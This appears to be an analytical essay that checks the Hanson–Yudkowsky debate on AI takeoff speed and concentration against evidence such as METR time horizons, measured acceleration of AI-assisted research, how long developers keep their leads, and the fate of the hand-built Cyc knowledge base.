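AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collected data on 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the trend it came. For example, if a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year and five years later it reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years.

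They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but many were in trends too irregular to say what should have come next. Only ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
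- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures

About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this kind, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they suspected had jumps. Grace still concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. In image recognition, the advance made by AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the deep-learning boom, was smaller than that.

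Most of this supports Hanson. However, of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. If that pattern is real, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a one-off.

The study's threshold is also very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. If a measure doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 145,000. An AI that could do one-minute tasks on Monday would have to do 2,400-hour tasks, more than a year of full-time work, on Tuesday for the study to count a ten-year jump. Much smaller jumps would be alarming too, but the study wouldn't count them.

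### The trend in task length

The best-known measure of recent progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of mostly software tasks and giving models the same tasks.

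The table uses figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later publications by METR and Anthropic. The last column shows how quickly the horizon must have doubled to get from one row to the next.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 5.6 months |
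| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 3.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3.4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unknown |

Every model in the table is fairly close to the line, but the horizon grew roughly two-hundredfold in under three years. The growth also sped up. In METR's January figures, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same release, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing.

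Nobody can tell from this series whether that slowdown has begun. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because its original suite contains too few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

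Two reanalyses have checked METR's time horizon series. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which sometimes rest on very few attempts. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, so the growth rate stays the same. But the growth rate could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. Only METR has the data to check this.

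The other reanalysis casts some doubt on the acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to study how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through that easier range between early 2023 and early 2025. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from how progress is measured, though this can't explain the growth since then.

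Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks into one score, also shows an acceleration. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the pace has been fairly steady. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 or 15 points a year for the trend since 2024.

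Progress looks less dramatic in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark them, while most real work is messier. This is a strong objection to reading METR's hours as hours of a working day, but it is weaker evidence about the whole industry because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

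The claim that progress has no sudden jumps gets the verdict "leaning for". The verdict can't be stronger, because people who expect FOOM can also accept a smooth curve until AI takes over its own improvement. The claim that progress is slow has done much worse. Even if Naam is right about the hours, models in 2026 do work that those in 2023 couldn't begin.

### When a test score leaps

Scores on single benchmarks have risen much less smoothly than these averages. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.5% to 63% within six months, reaching 30% in July.

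A smooth improvement can produce a leap like this. Suppose a game takes twenty correct moves in a row. A player who gets each move right 77% of the time will finish about one game in 200, because 0.77²⁰ is 0.005. At 94% per move the player finishes 29% of games, and at 98% it finishes 67%. ARC-AGI-3 has its own scoring rules, but scores on any test that requires many things to go right will rise little for a long time and then a lot.

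The software around a model also affects its score. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation also ran it with features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage what it had seen so far, and the same model's score rose from 63% to 99.9%. People who use AI care about the whole system, so the higher score may well be more useful, but a chart that mixed the two set-ups would wrongly suggest that the model itself had improved.

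Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no one has a good scale for AI capability. A rise of one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, whereas a rise of ten points on a benchmark can mean a large gain in ability or almost none. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. People who say that AI capability jumped need a scale with equal steps, and so do people who say that it didn't.

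The size of historical jumps also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

Yudkowsky's best example of a jump in ability is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys but can do little more, while humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees and developed mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, so large gains were still available. He expected AI companies to pursue every useful ability they could, which would leave few such gains. *Yudkowsky Contra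 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales soar overnight once it does.

If Christiano is right, jumps should mostly occur in areas developers haven't been trying to improve. ARC-AGI-3 fits this fairly well, because it was a new kind of test in March 2026. The broad indices, which cover abilities that developers have worked on for years, moved much more steadily.

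### The olympiad gold medal

Mathematical competitions were another neglected area when Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano explained that many olympiad problems suit machines and that a program could get lucky in one of the four contests before the deadline. But he thought the hardest problems seemed far out of reach.

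In July 2025 both Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A prediction market on this resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is two to one in his favour, though neither man had expected it. One commenter had put the probability at 30%. The prediction market stood at 58% soon after it opened, before a trader who thought this far too high bet it down to 40%.

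Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. But he thought it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems.

The path to gold was less abrupt than Christiano's surprise suggests. An AI had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, and he had said beforehand that a bronze or silver wouldn't surprise him. AI passed through the intermediate stage that a gradualist would expect, but it got from silver to gold in a year, so Christiano was wrong more about the speed of progress than about how gradual it would be.

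### AI that helps build AI

FOOM depends on AI that improves AI, which none of these tests measures directly. This has begun, at least in part. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". The intern carries out well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities.

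These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher speaking for himself, modelled the difference. If researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and each result needs a fixed amount of both, then writing code eight times faster makes research only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, times faster. Even if code took no time to write, research would only go twice as fast. If a laboratory's output of code rises by far more than that, much of the extra code must be for ideas that nobody would have tried before. Some of those ideas will pay off, but they are probably worth less on average. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

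Asking the researchers doesn't help much. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were estimating in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence too. People answered with little thought, and their estimates of their own productivity don't show that the company sped up twelvefold.

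The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index.

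METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The true figure might be lower. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much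 of the conclusion on trust.

Anthropic's own published estimates had stayed below a doubling, at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 in the later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. He ruled out that reading only because of the internal models.

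This matters for the claim that gradual progress gives warning, because from outside the same progress looked like one jump, and most of the people who could see the acceleration worked for the company. Even they may have been late to recognize it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The verdict on warning is "leaning for", since the world has had years of public notice that AI is improving and now has a rough measure of AI speeding up its own development, although that measure exists because one company gave outsiders access.

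### Can the feedback sustain itself?

A doubling of pace is large, but it isn't FOOM. What matters is how much progress the next doubling takes.

If the pace of AI progress doubles every time AI advances by another fixed amount, the second doubling takes half as long as the first and the third a quarter as long. In theory, the pace then becomes infinite within a few years. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the one before, the doublings come at regular intervals, which is still very fast but never explosive. If each needs more than twice as much, the doublings come increasingly far apart and the feedback fades. METR has measured one doubling, at one company, which is consistent with all three cases.

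There is little evidence about what comes next. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, with no human help, less than a year away.

But the speed-up still depends on people. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that in METR's view AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He added that METR thought the pace could, by default, increase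 further. The tests that METR's staff found useless are a reason to doubt AI's judgment about which experiments are worth running. If AI can write code but lacks that judgment, human judgment will limit the pace more and more as everything else speeds up. That limit won't last if AI's judgment improves as quickly as its coding did.

FOOM is "not yet testable", because no AI can carry on its own development without people. Progress so far looks more like Christiano's version, in which AI is a mediocre researcher before it is a great one, than a machine going from powerless to dominant within weeks. Yudkowsky can reply that the mediocre stage could be short, and METR's report doesn't rule this out.

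The speed-up also weakens Hanson's case against UberTool, the imaginary company whose tools improve one another. Anthropic has come closer to being such a company than Douglas Engelbart's team ever did, and it keeps its best models to itself for months while it uses them to build the next ones. But Hanson also argued that such a company wouldn't leave its competitors behind. Anthropic's speed-up contradicts that only if its rivals lack similar tools.

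## Has progress been shared among many developers?

Whether Anthropic's rivals can match its speed-up depends on how easily improvements spread between developers, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in December 2008.

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements, and the further gains they made possible, to stay mostly with that AI. At the time, someone writing a chess program could get a database of recorded games but could not buy the concepts another program had learned from such games, because the programs were too different inside. He thought even two copies of one program would end up with thoughts in different languages if each saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on its own concept of it. He expected the same barrier to apply to improvements in the code. He allowed that closely related AIs might be designed to exchange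 what they had learned, and that a major new algorithm might be worth selling.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that the variety was a sign of a young technology. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Then people learned what worked, and those who kept to unusual designs fell behind. He expected AI designs to converge too, after which groups with a common standard would accumulate improvements faster than a loner starting from scratch.

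A day later Hanson explained that his view depended on how AI improves. If it improves mostly by accumulating many small, modular pieces, and developers share a basic design, the whole industry can grow very fast without one project getting far ahead. But one project might get far ahead if a few discoveries about the basic design matter most. Twenty discoveries that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought even that was far too little for one small project to take over the world, and he saw no evidence that so many powerful discoveries remained to be made.

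### Designs converged

Hanson was right about convergence. In 2008 researchers were working on logical reasoning, probabilistic models, hand-built knowledge bases and small neural networks, which had little in common. Neural networks took over much of the field after 2012. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a type of neural network in which each part of the input can draw directly on every other part. Nearly all the leading language models are now transformers or close variants, and developers use the same design for images and speech. A technique that makes transformers cheaper to train is therefore useful to almost everyone in the industry.

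This prediction held. Yudkowsky's argument depended on designs staying too different to exchange parts. He said that he was describing the present and that anyone who expected a change had to argue for it, which Hanson did within days.

### Methods spread quickly

A common design makes it easier to copy a rival's method, and developers have had several ways to learn what their rivals are doing. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and published a description of its training method. People also take know-how with them when they change jobs, including knowledge of what didn't work, which companies rarely publish. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

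DeepSeek's model was also open-weight, meaning the company published the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model or train it further. A competitor can therefore take the whole system, which goes well beyond the trade in parts that Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

Competitors can partly copy even a closed model by asking it many thousands of questions and training another model on the replies, a technique called distillation. By 2023 hobbyists were using GPT-4's answers to improve versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Developers can forbid this in their terms of service, but it is hard to prevent entirely because they sell access to their models' answers.

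The claim that methods spread between developers is also rated "held", with the reservation that developers now publish less. OpenAI gave GPT-3's size and described its design in 2020, but withheld these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Learned knowledge is harder to exchange

Yudkowsky did better on the narrower question of whether two AIs can exchange what they have learned. The most direct method would be to average their weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in a network affects the others. This usually fails if the networks were trained separately.

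Suppose a network has two internal units. Unit A responds to cats and feeds the "cat" output, while unit B responds to dogs and feeds the "dog" output. A second network has learned the same thing with the units' roles reversed, and both networks work perfectly. If someone averages their weights, each unit responds at half strength to both animals, and each output takes half its input from each unit. A picture of a cat then gives both outputs the same score, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the combined network can't tell cats from dogs. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits, so two networks won't have their units in the same order by chance.

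Averaging can work when both models began as copies of the same partly trained model, because their units then tend to keep the same roles. Developers use this to combine specialised versions of one model, which is close to the exception Yudkowsky allowed for related AIs. They can also connect different kinds of network, for example by training a small link between an image model and a language model. Developers have less reason to join two language models, since both have learned from much the same text.

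If the question is about direct exchange, the readers who sided with Yudkowsky over the 2023 essay on sharing therefore have the better argument, and Hanson's claim is rated "leaning against."

However, Yudkowsky was mistaken about what would follow. Language models don't need the special language he thought two minds would need to share knowledge, because they all learn to read and write human languages. One model can teach another through written explanations and worked solutions. Yudkowsky correctly predicted that cheap computing would make it easier to share data and repeat the learning than to transfer finished concepts. He took this as a reason for improvements to stay local, but a rival that knows the method and can get similar data can repeat the learning too.

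### How long do leads last?

OpenAI had a large lead in the first year after GPT-4's release. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that GPT-4 was well ahead and OpenAI had most of the business when they first described the market in September 2023. A year later, they found the market in flux.

The table shows the gaps that followed, mostly measured on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The data on how often the lead changed come from The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the scores for Claude Fable 5 come from the news site ProPakistani.

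| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over all other models, from March 2023 | About a year | Epoch AI |
| o1 over all other models, the second-longest lead | Just over three months | Epoch AI |
| Typical leading model since February 2024 | About seven weeks | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro, 2026 | One point, 161 to 160 | ProPakistani |
| American over Chinese developers since 2023 | Seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

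The leading model changed 17 times after GPT-4 lost the lead, according to The Decoder. That count can include a company overtaking its own model, so it somewhat overstates the competition between companies. Anthropic's return to the top is better evidence for Hanson. Before Fable 5, the company's last leading model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, ProPakistani reports. If improvements stayed with the company that made them and compounded there, Anthropic should have found it very hard to regain the lead after so long.

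Open-weight models are further behind. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint first at 53 points in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). Later that month, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). That would put it about 7 points behind the two leaders, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 the same month, which widened the gap to about 12. A single release can therefore change the gap substantially. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so this gap is largely the same as the one between the United States and China, and the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

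Hanson expected the leader in a race to emulate brains to be not much more than a year ahead. The gaps between leading AI developers have been shorter than that, and even the longest gap between the United States and China, 14 months, was only slightly longer. The claim that developers stay close together is therefore rated "leaning for".

The verdict isn't "held", partly because months are a poor measure of how much a lead matters. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every three to four months, a developer seven months behind has AI that can complete tasks only a third to a fifth as long as the leader's can. A seven-month gap would have mattered much less when progress was slower.

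GPT-4's lead is also a weak test of Yudkowsky's view. Competitors caught up with OpenAI despite its year's head start, but Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI that could do much of the research needed to build its successor, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

### How one developer could still pull away

In a live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience backed Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

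Some readers of his account thought he focused too narrowly on one small team with a powerful new design. One pointed out that the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, had got ahead and stayed ahead through secrecy and ample funding, without needing any one breakthrough. The same reader thought large technology companies were doing something similar on a smaller scale by gradually accumulating trade secrets.

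The leading AI developers have since become much more like this. They depend on enormous amounts of computing power, funded by the capital spending of a few companies. A larger developer can also spread its costs over more customers. If a model costs $2 billion to train, a developer with 20 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 200 million has to recover only $10. The larger developer can attract still more customers by lowering its prices or paying for a better model. Korinek and Vipra warn in *Concentrating Intelligence* that such economies of scale could tip the market towards a few firms. They are also concerned about companies that control several stages of production, such as a cloud provider that also develops models.

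No single firm dominates the market so far. If the anonymous reports are right, Anthropic's revenue is now close to OpenAI's, although OpenAI had most of the market three years ago. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) also rejects the idea that the technology naturally favours a single supplier, and describes the industry as highly innovative despite having few companies. It argues that some market power may be necessary to reward innovation, and that attempts to limit it could eventually raise prices and reduce quality. On this view, the leaks Hanson describes have a drawback, because a company that expects rivals to copy its discoveries has less reason to pay for them and more reason to keep them secret.

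Published comparisons can also miss a company's lead if its best model is unreleased. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A company can withhold a model for good safety reasons and still learn from building it, but outsiders then have no score to compare.

AI-assisted research could also widen a lead, even if rivals soon copy it. Suppose one developer is seven months ahead and AI doubles its pace, while its rival takes another seven months to do the same. By then the leader has made fourteen months of progress at the old pace and the rival has made seven, so the gap has grown from seven months of progress to fourteen. Once the rival's pace doubles too, it is still seven months behind, but the leader's advantage in ability is twice as large as before.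 If the rival never finds out how to speed up, the gap keeps growing.

A government might be better than a company at keeping such a secret. One commenter on Hanson's account noted that his arguments don't apply well to a state that starts with a large share of the world's research resources. Hanson argued separately that governments would be too slow to see what was coming. He considered the wartime project to build an atomic bomb an exception, and noted that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers hadn't worked for long. The commenter replied that the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and that four years would be a very long lead in human-level AI. Even the 14-month gap between American and Chinese models could matter.

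### A few rivals or a whole economy?

In 2008 Hanson imagined a large community of developers who had real customers, used common standards and improved one another's work. Several closely matched companies would fall well short of that, though they would be enough to show that no single developer is pulling far ahead.

Hanson (2019) still expected this in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which discussed a report by the technologist Eric Drexler, who proposed that powerful AI would be safer as many narrow services, often from separate firms. Hanson compared the fear of a few dominant AIs with Marx's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry and that these monopolists would merge into a few giants. He wrote that most scholars no longer expect this, because a firm usually does better to buy what it needs unless the work requires close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract.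 He thought that much of the concentration in technology came from policy, such as taxes on trade between firms but not within them, and the fixed cost of complying with regulations.

Frontier AI doesn't look much like that community. Since 2023, every model to set a record on the Capabilities Index has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and only a few American companies can afford to compete for the lead. Hanson's own reasoning also implies that a big firm has an advantage in training a large model, because the data, chips and training have to fit together closely.

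Hanson foresaw one way of spreading the gains when he suggested in 2008 that developers who feared a competitor would succeed first could exchange shares. Google competes with Anthropic but is also a large investor in it, so Google will profit if Anthropic wins. So far, though, such investments have linked companies that were already rich.

The use of AI is much more widespread than its development. Any firm can rent a leading model, and a small one can adapt an open-weight model without training its own. A programmer who builds a product on Claude takes part in the AI economy, but has little influence over the next model and can lose access to the current one. The claim that AI development is spread across the economy is rated "leaning against", while the evidence favours the weaker claim that several rivals stay close together.

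Wide use of AI could later spread the gains more evenly. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model an economy in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. At first, mostly large firms can afford it, and they gain market share. Once AI is common enough, new and smaller users enter and take back some of that share. This result concerns the firms that use AI, so their markets could become less concentrated even if the same few companies kept supplying the AI models.

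## Did AI turn out to be many special tools or one general method?

Hanson expected a large community of developers partly because he thought a mind has too many parts for one firm to build. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he explained that he based his view of intelligence as many tools, none of them fully general, on other kinds of tools. He argued that most of what people learn at school or work is specific, as is most of what gives one company or country an advantage over another, and that the few very general tools account for little of the total value. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most progress comes in small pieces, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different.

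Hanson thought people resist the idea that intelligence consists of many small skills because they picture it as something academics have. They assume that the mathematician John von Neumann was better at about five deep things, not at 100,000 small ones. Hanson preferred to compare a mind to a city. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of how the city is organised, yet nobody really understands why it works so well. He argued that cities improve when people get many details right, and that no one worries about a genius discovering the theory of cities and building one that takes over the world.

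He explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees in a similar way. Our ancestors became somewhat better at watching others, copying them and controlling their hands and mouths, until knowledge could accumulate from one generation to the next. On this account, most of the human advantage comes from accumulated knowledge, and the brain's design changed very little.

If human-level AI requires many separate parts, it is unlikely to arrive surprisingly early. Suppose it takes N steps, done one after another, that each take a random time, and that the total averages 200 years. If the chance of finishing a step is constant while people work on it, the standard deviation of the total is 200/√N years. With one step, that is 200 years, so AI could arrive at almost any time. With 100 steps, it is 20 years, which matches Hanson's guess that the total would vary by about 10%.

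But the wait also depends on how fast the parts are built. Ten thousand parts would take 200 years at 50 a year, but only ten years at 1,000 a year. Hanson took the pace from his 2012 survey, whose respondents had mostly watched people build the parts by hand. A method that built them automatically would shorten the wait.

### The hand-built mind

Cyc, Douglas Lenat's database of common-sense facts, was the purest attempt to build the parts by hand. His earlier programs had produced promising discoveries and then stopped producing them, which he blamed on a lack of knowledge. From 1984 his staff typed in facts as logical statements, for example by linking "Bob" to "engineer" with "works as", and a separate program drew conclusions from them. Lenat planned to continue by hand until Cyc contained enough knowledge to read and learn on its own.

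In 2008 Hanson called the size and scope of Lenat's Cyc database spectacular. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. He added in the comments that an AI able to use Cyc should be feasible well before one able to use ordinary human writing. When a reader doubted this, another asked whether the doubter imagined an AI that would ignore curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web. Developers later trained language models in almost exactly this way.

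Yudkowsky objected that Cyc contained labels rather than knowledge. In the exchange he and Hanson reprinted, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but its facts about the world would become meaningless, because their meaning had come from the person reading them. A chimpanzee trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" doesn't know any geography, and Yudkowsky thought Cyc was far behind the chimpanzee.

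Hanson replied that conversation is a real ability, and that people would also lose it if someone replaced every word they heard with a random one. He was right that the test was too strict, but Cyc was limited to the connections its staff had thought of and typed in. Language models learn such connections from an enormous number of examples, even though their software turns every piece of text into an arbitrary number before training starts.

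There were too many common-sense facts to enter by hand. Even *Cats have four legs* needs exceptions for injured cats and cats born with five. According to an article by David Auerbach quoted in *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, Cyc had 5 million assertions after more than 25 years, and Lenat had said it would need 100 million to reason as a person does. At 200,000 a year, the other 95 million would take 475 years.

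Uncertainty was another difficulty for Cyc. Lenat (1995) distrusted numerical probabilities because nobody knows which figure to enter. When you see someone, for example, you very likely see their nose but not their heart, but it is unclear whether the probability should be 0.99982 or some other number. Yudkowsky counted Cyc's lack of probabilistic reasoning among its faults. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training sets these figures, so no one has to make them up.

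By 2011 Hanson had retreated a little. He acknowledged that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format. Cyc did find some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that helped doctors find patients with particular conditions and showed its chain of reasoning. Another version, built for banks, flagged a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other.

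Hanson was clearly wrong to expect that AI would have to start from hand-coded knowledge. None of the leading language models depends on Cyc, a hand-coded knowledge base. Still, a system whose reasoning an auditor can follow is worth having.

### Knowledge without the typing

Lenat's lesson was that AI learned slowly because it knew so little, and that people would have to type the knowledge in. The first part has held up well. A language model trained on a large share of what people have written can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, while a network that starts with no knowledge might need thousands.

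In the 2011 debate, Hanson imagined leaving a group of people with better-designed brains alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had accumulated far more knowledge. Yudkowsky expected a good enough design to make most of that knowledge unnecessary. Developers have behaved more as Hanson would have predicted. They spend heavily on collecting and filtering text, and according to the 2023 LessWrong essay that scored the debate, Google's PaLM 2 paper credited more people with work on data than on architecture.

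The claim that human knowledge matters is therefore rated "leaning for". It isn't rated "held" because models increasingly learn from material written by other models and from their own attempts at problems, so they might eventually need much less from people.

Hanson was only partly right, though. He expected knowledge to be the hard part because someone would have to put it into a form that machines could use. Instead, networks learned law, chemistry and cookery through one general procedure, predicting the next piece of text and being adjusted after each error, without anyone writing a separate program for each subject. Human knowledge turned out to be essential, which supports the case for a long wait, but it was also easy to transfer, which does not.

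### A mind on a 1996 desktop

In December 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. He thought evolution had designed the brain poorly, but said his guess had "no real numbers behind it". In 2011 Hanson thought that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to use old methods more vigorously, and he gave new architectures little credit.

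The amount of computation needed for training supports Hanson. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. A good desktop computer of 2008, at perhaps 5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, would have needed more than 60,000 years to do that many. Even the fastest supercomputer of that year, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have needed three years at full speed. The neural networks that took over the field after 2012 were also an old idea that became far more useful once researchers could run large ones on graphics cards.

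Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it. A small language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers needs about 14 billion operations for each piece of a word it writes. With enough memory, the same 2008 desktop could have written about three pieces a second. A commenter on the essay counted this in Yudkowsky's favor, because it suggests that thinking takes little computation compared with finding the right program. The essayist replied that models this small are far less capable than the best ones and, unlike people, don't keep learning once trained.

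Another commenter imagined sending either today's chips or today's research papers back to 2008, and thought the papers would have been more useful because people had little use for so much computing power until they had the right algorithms. The papers would certainly have saved years of work, and the transformer, a new architecture, deserves more credit than Hanson's remark gives it. But the supercomputer figure shows that a small team with the papers and a few ordinary computers still couldn't have trained GPT-3.

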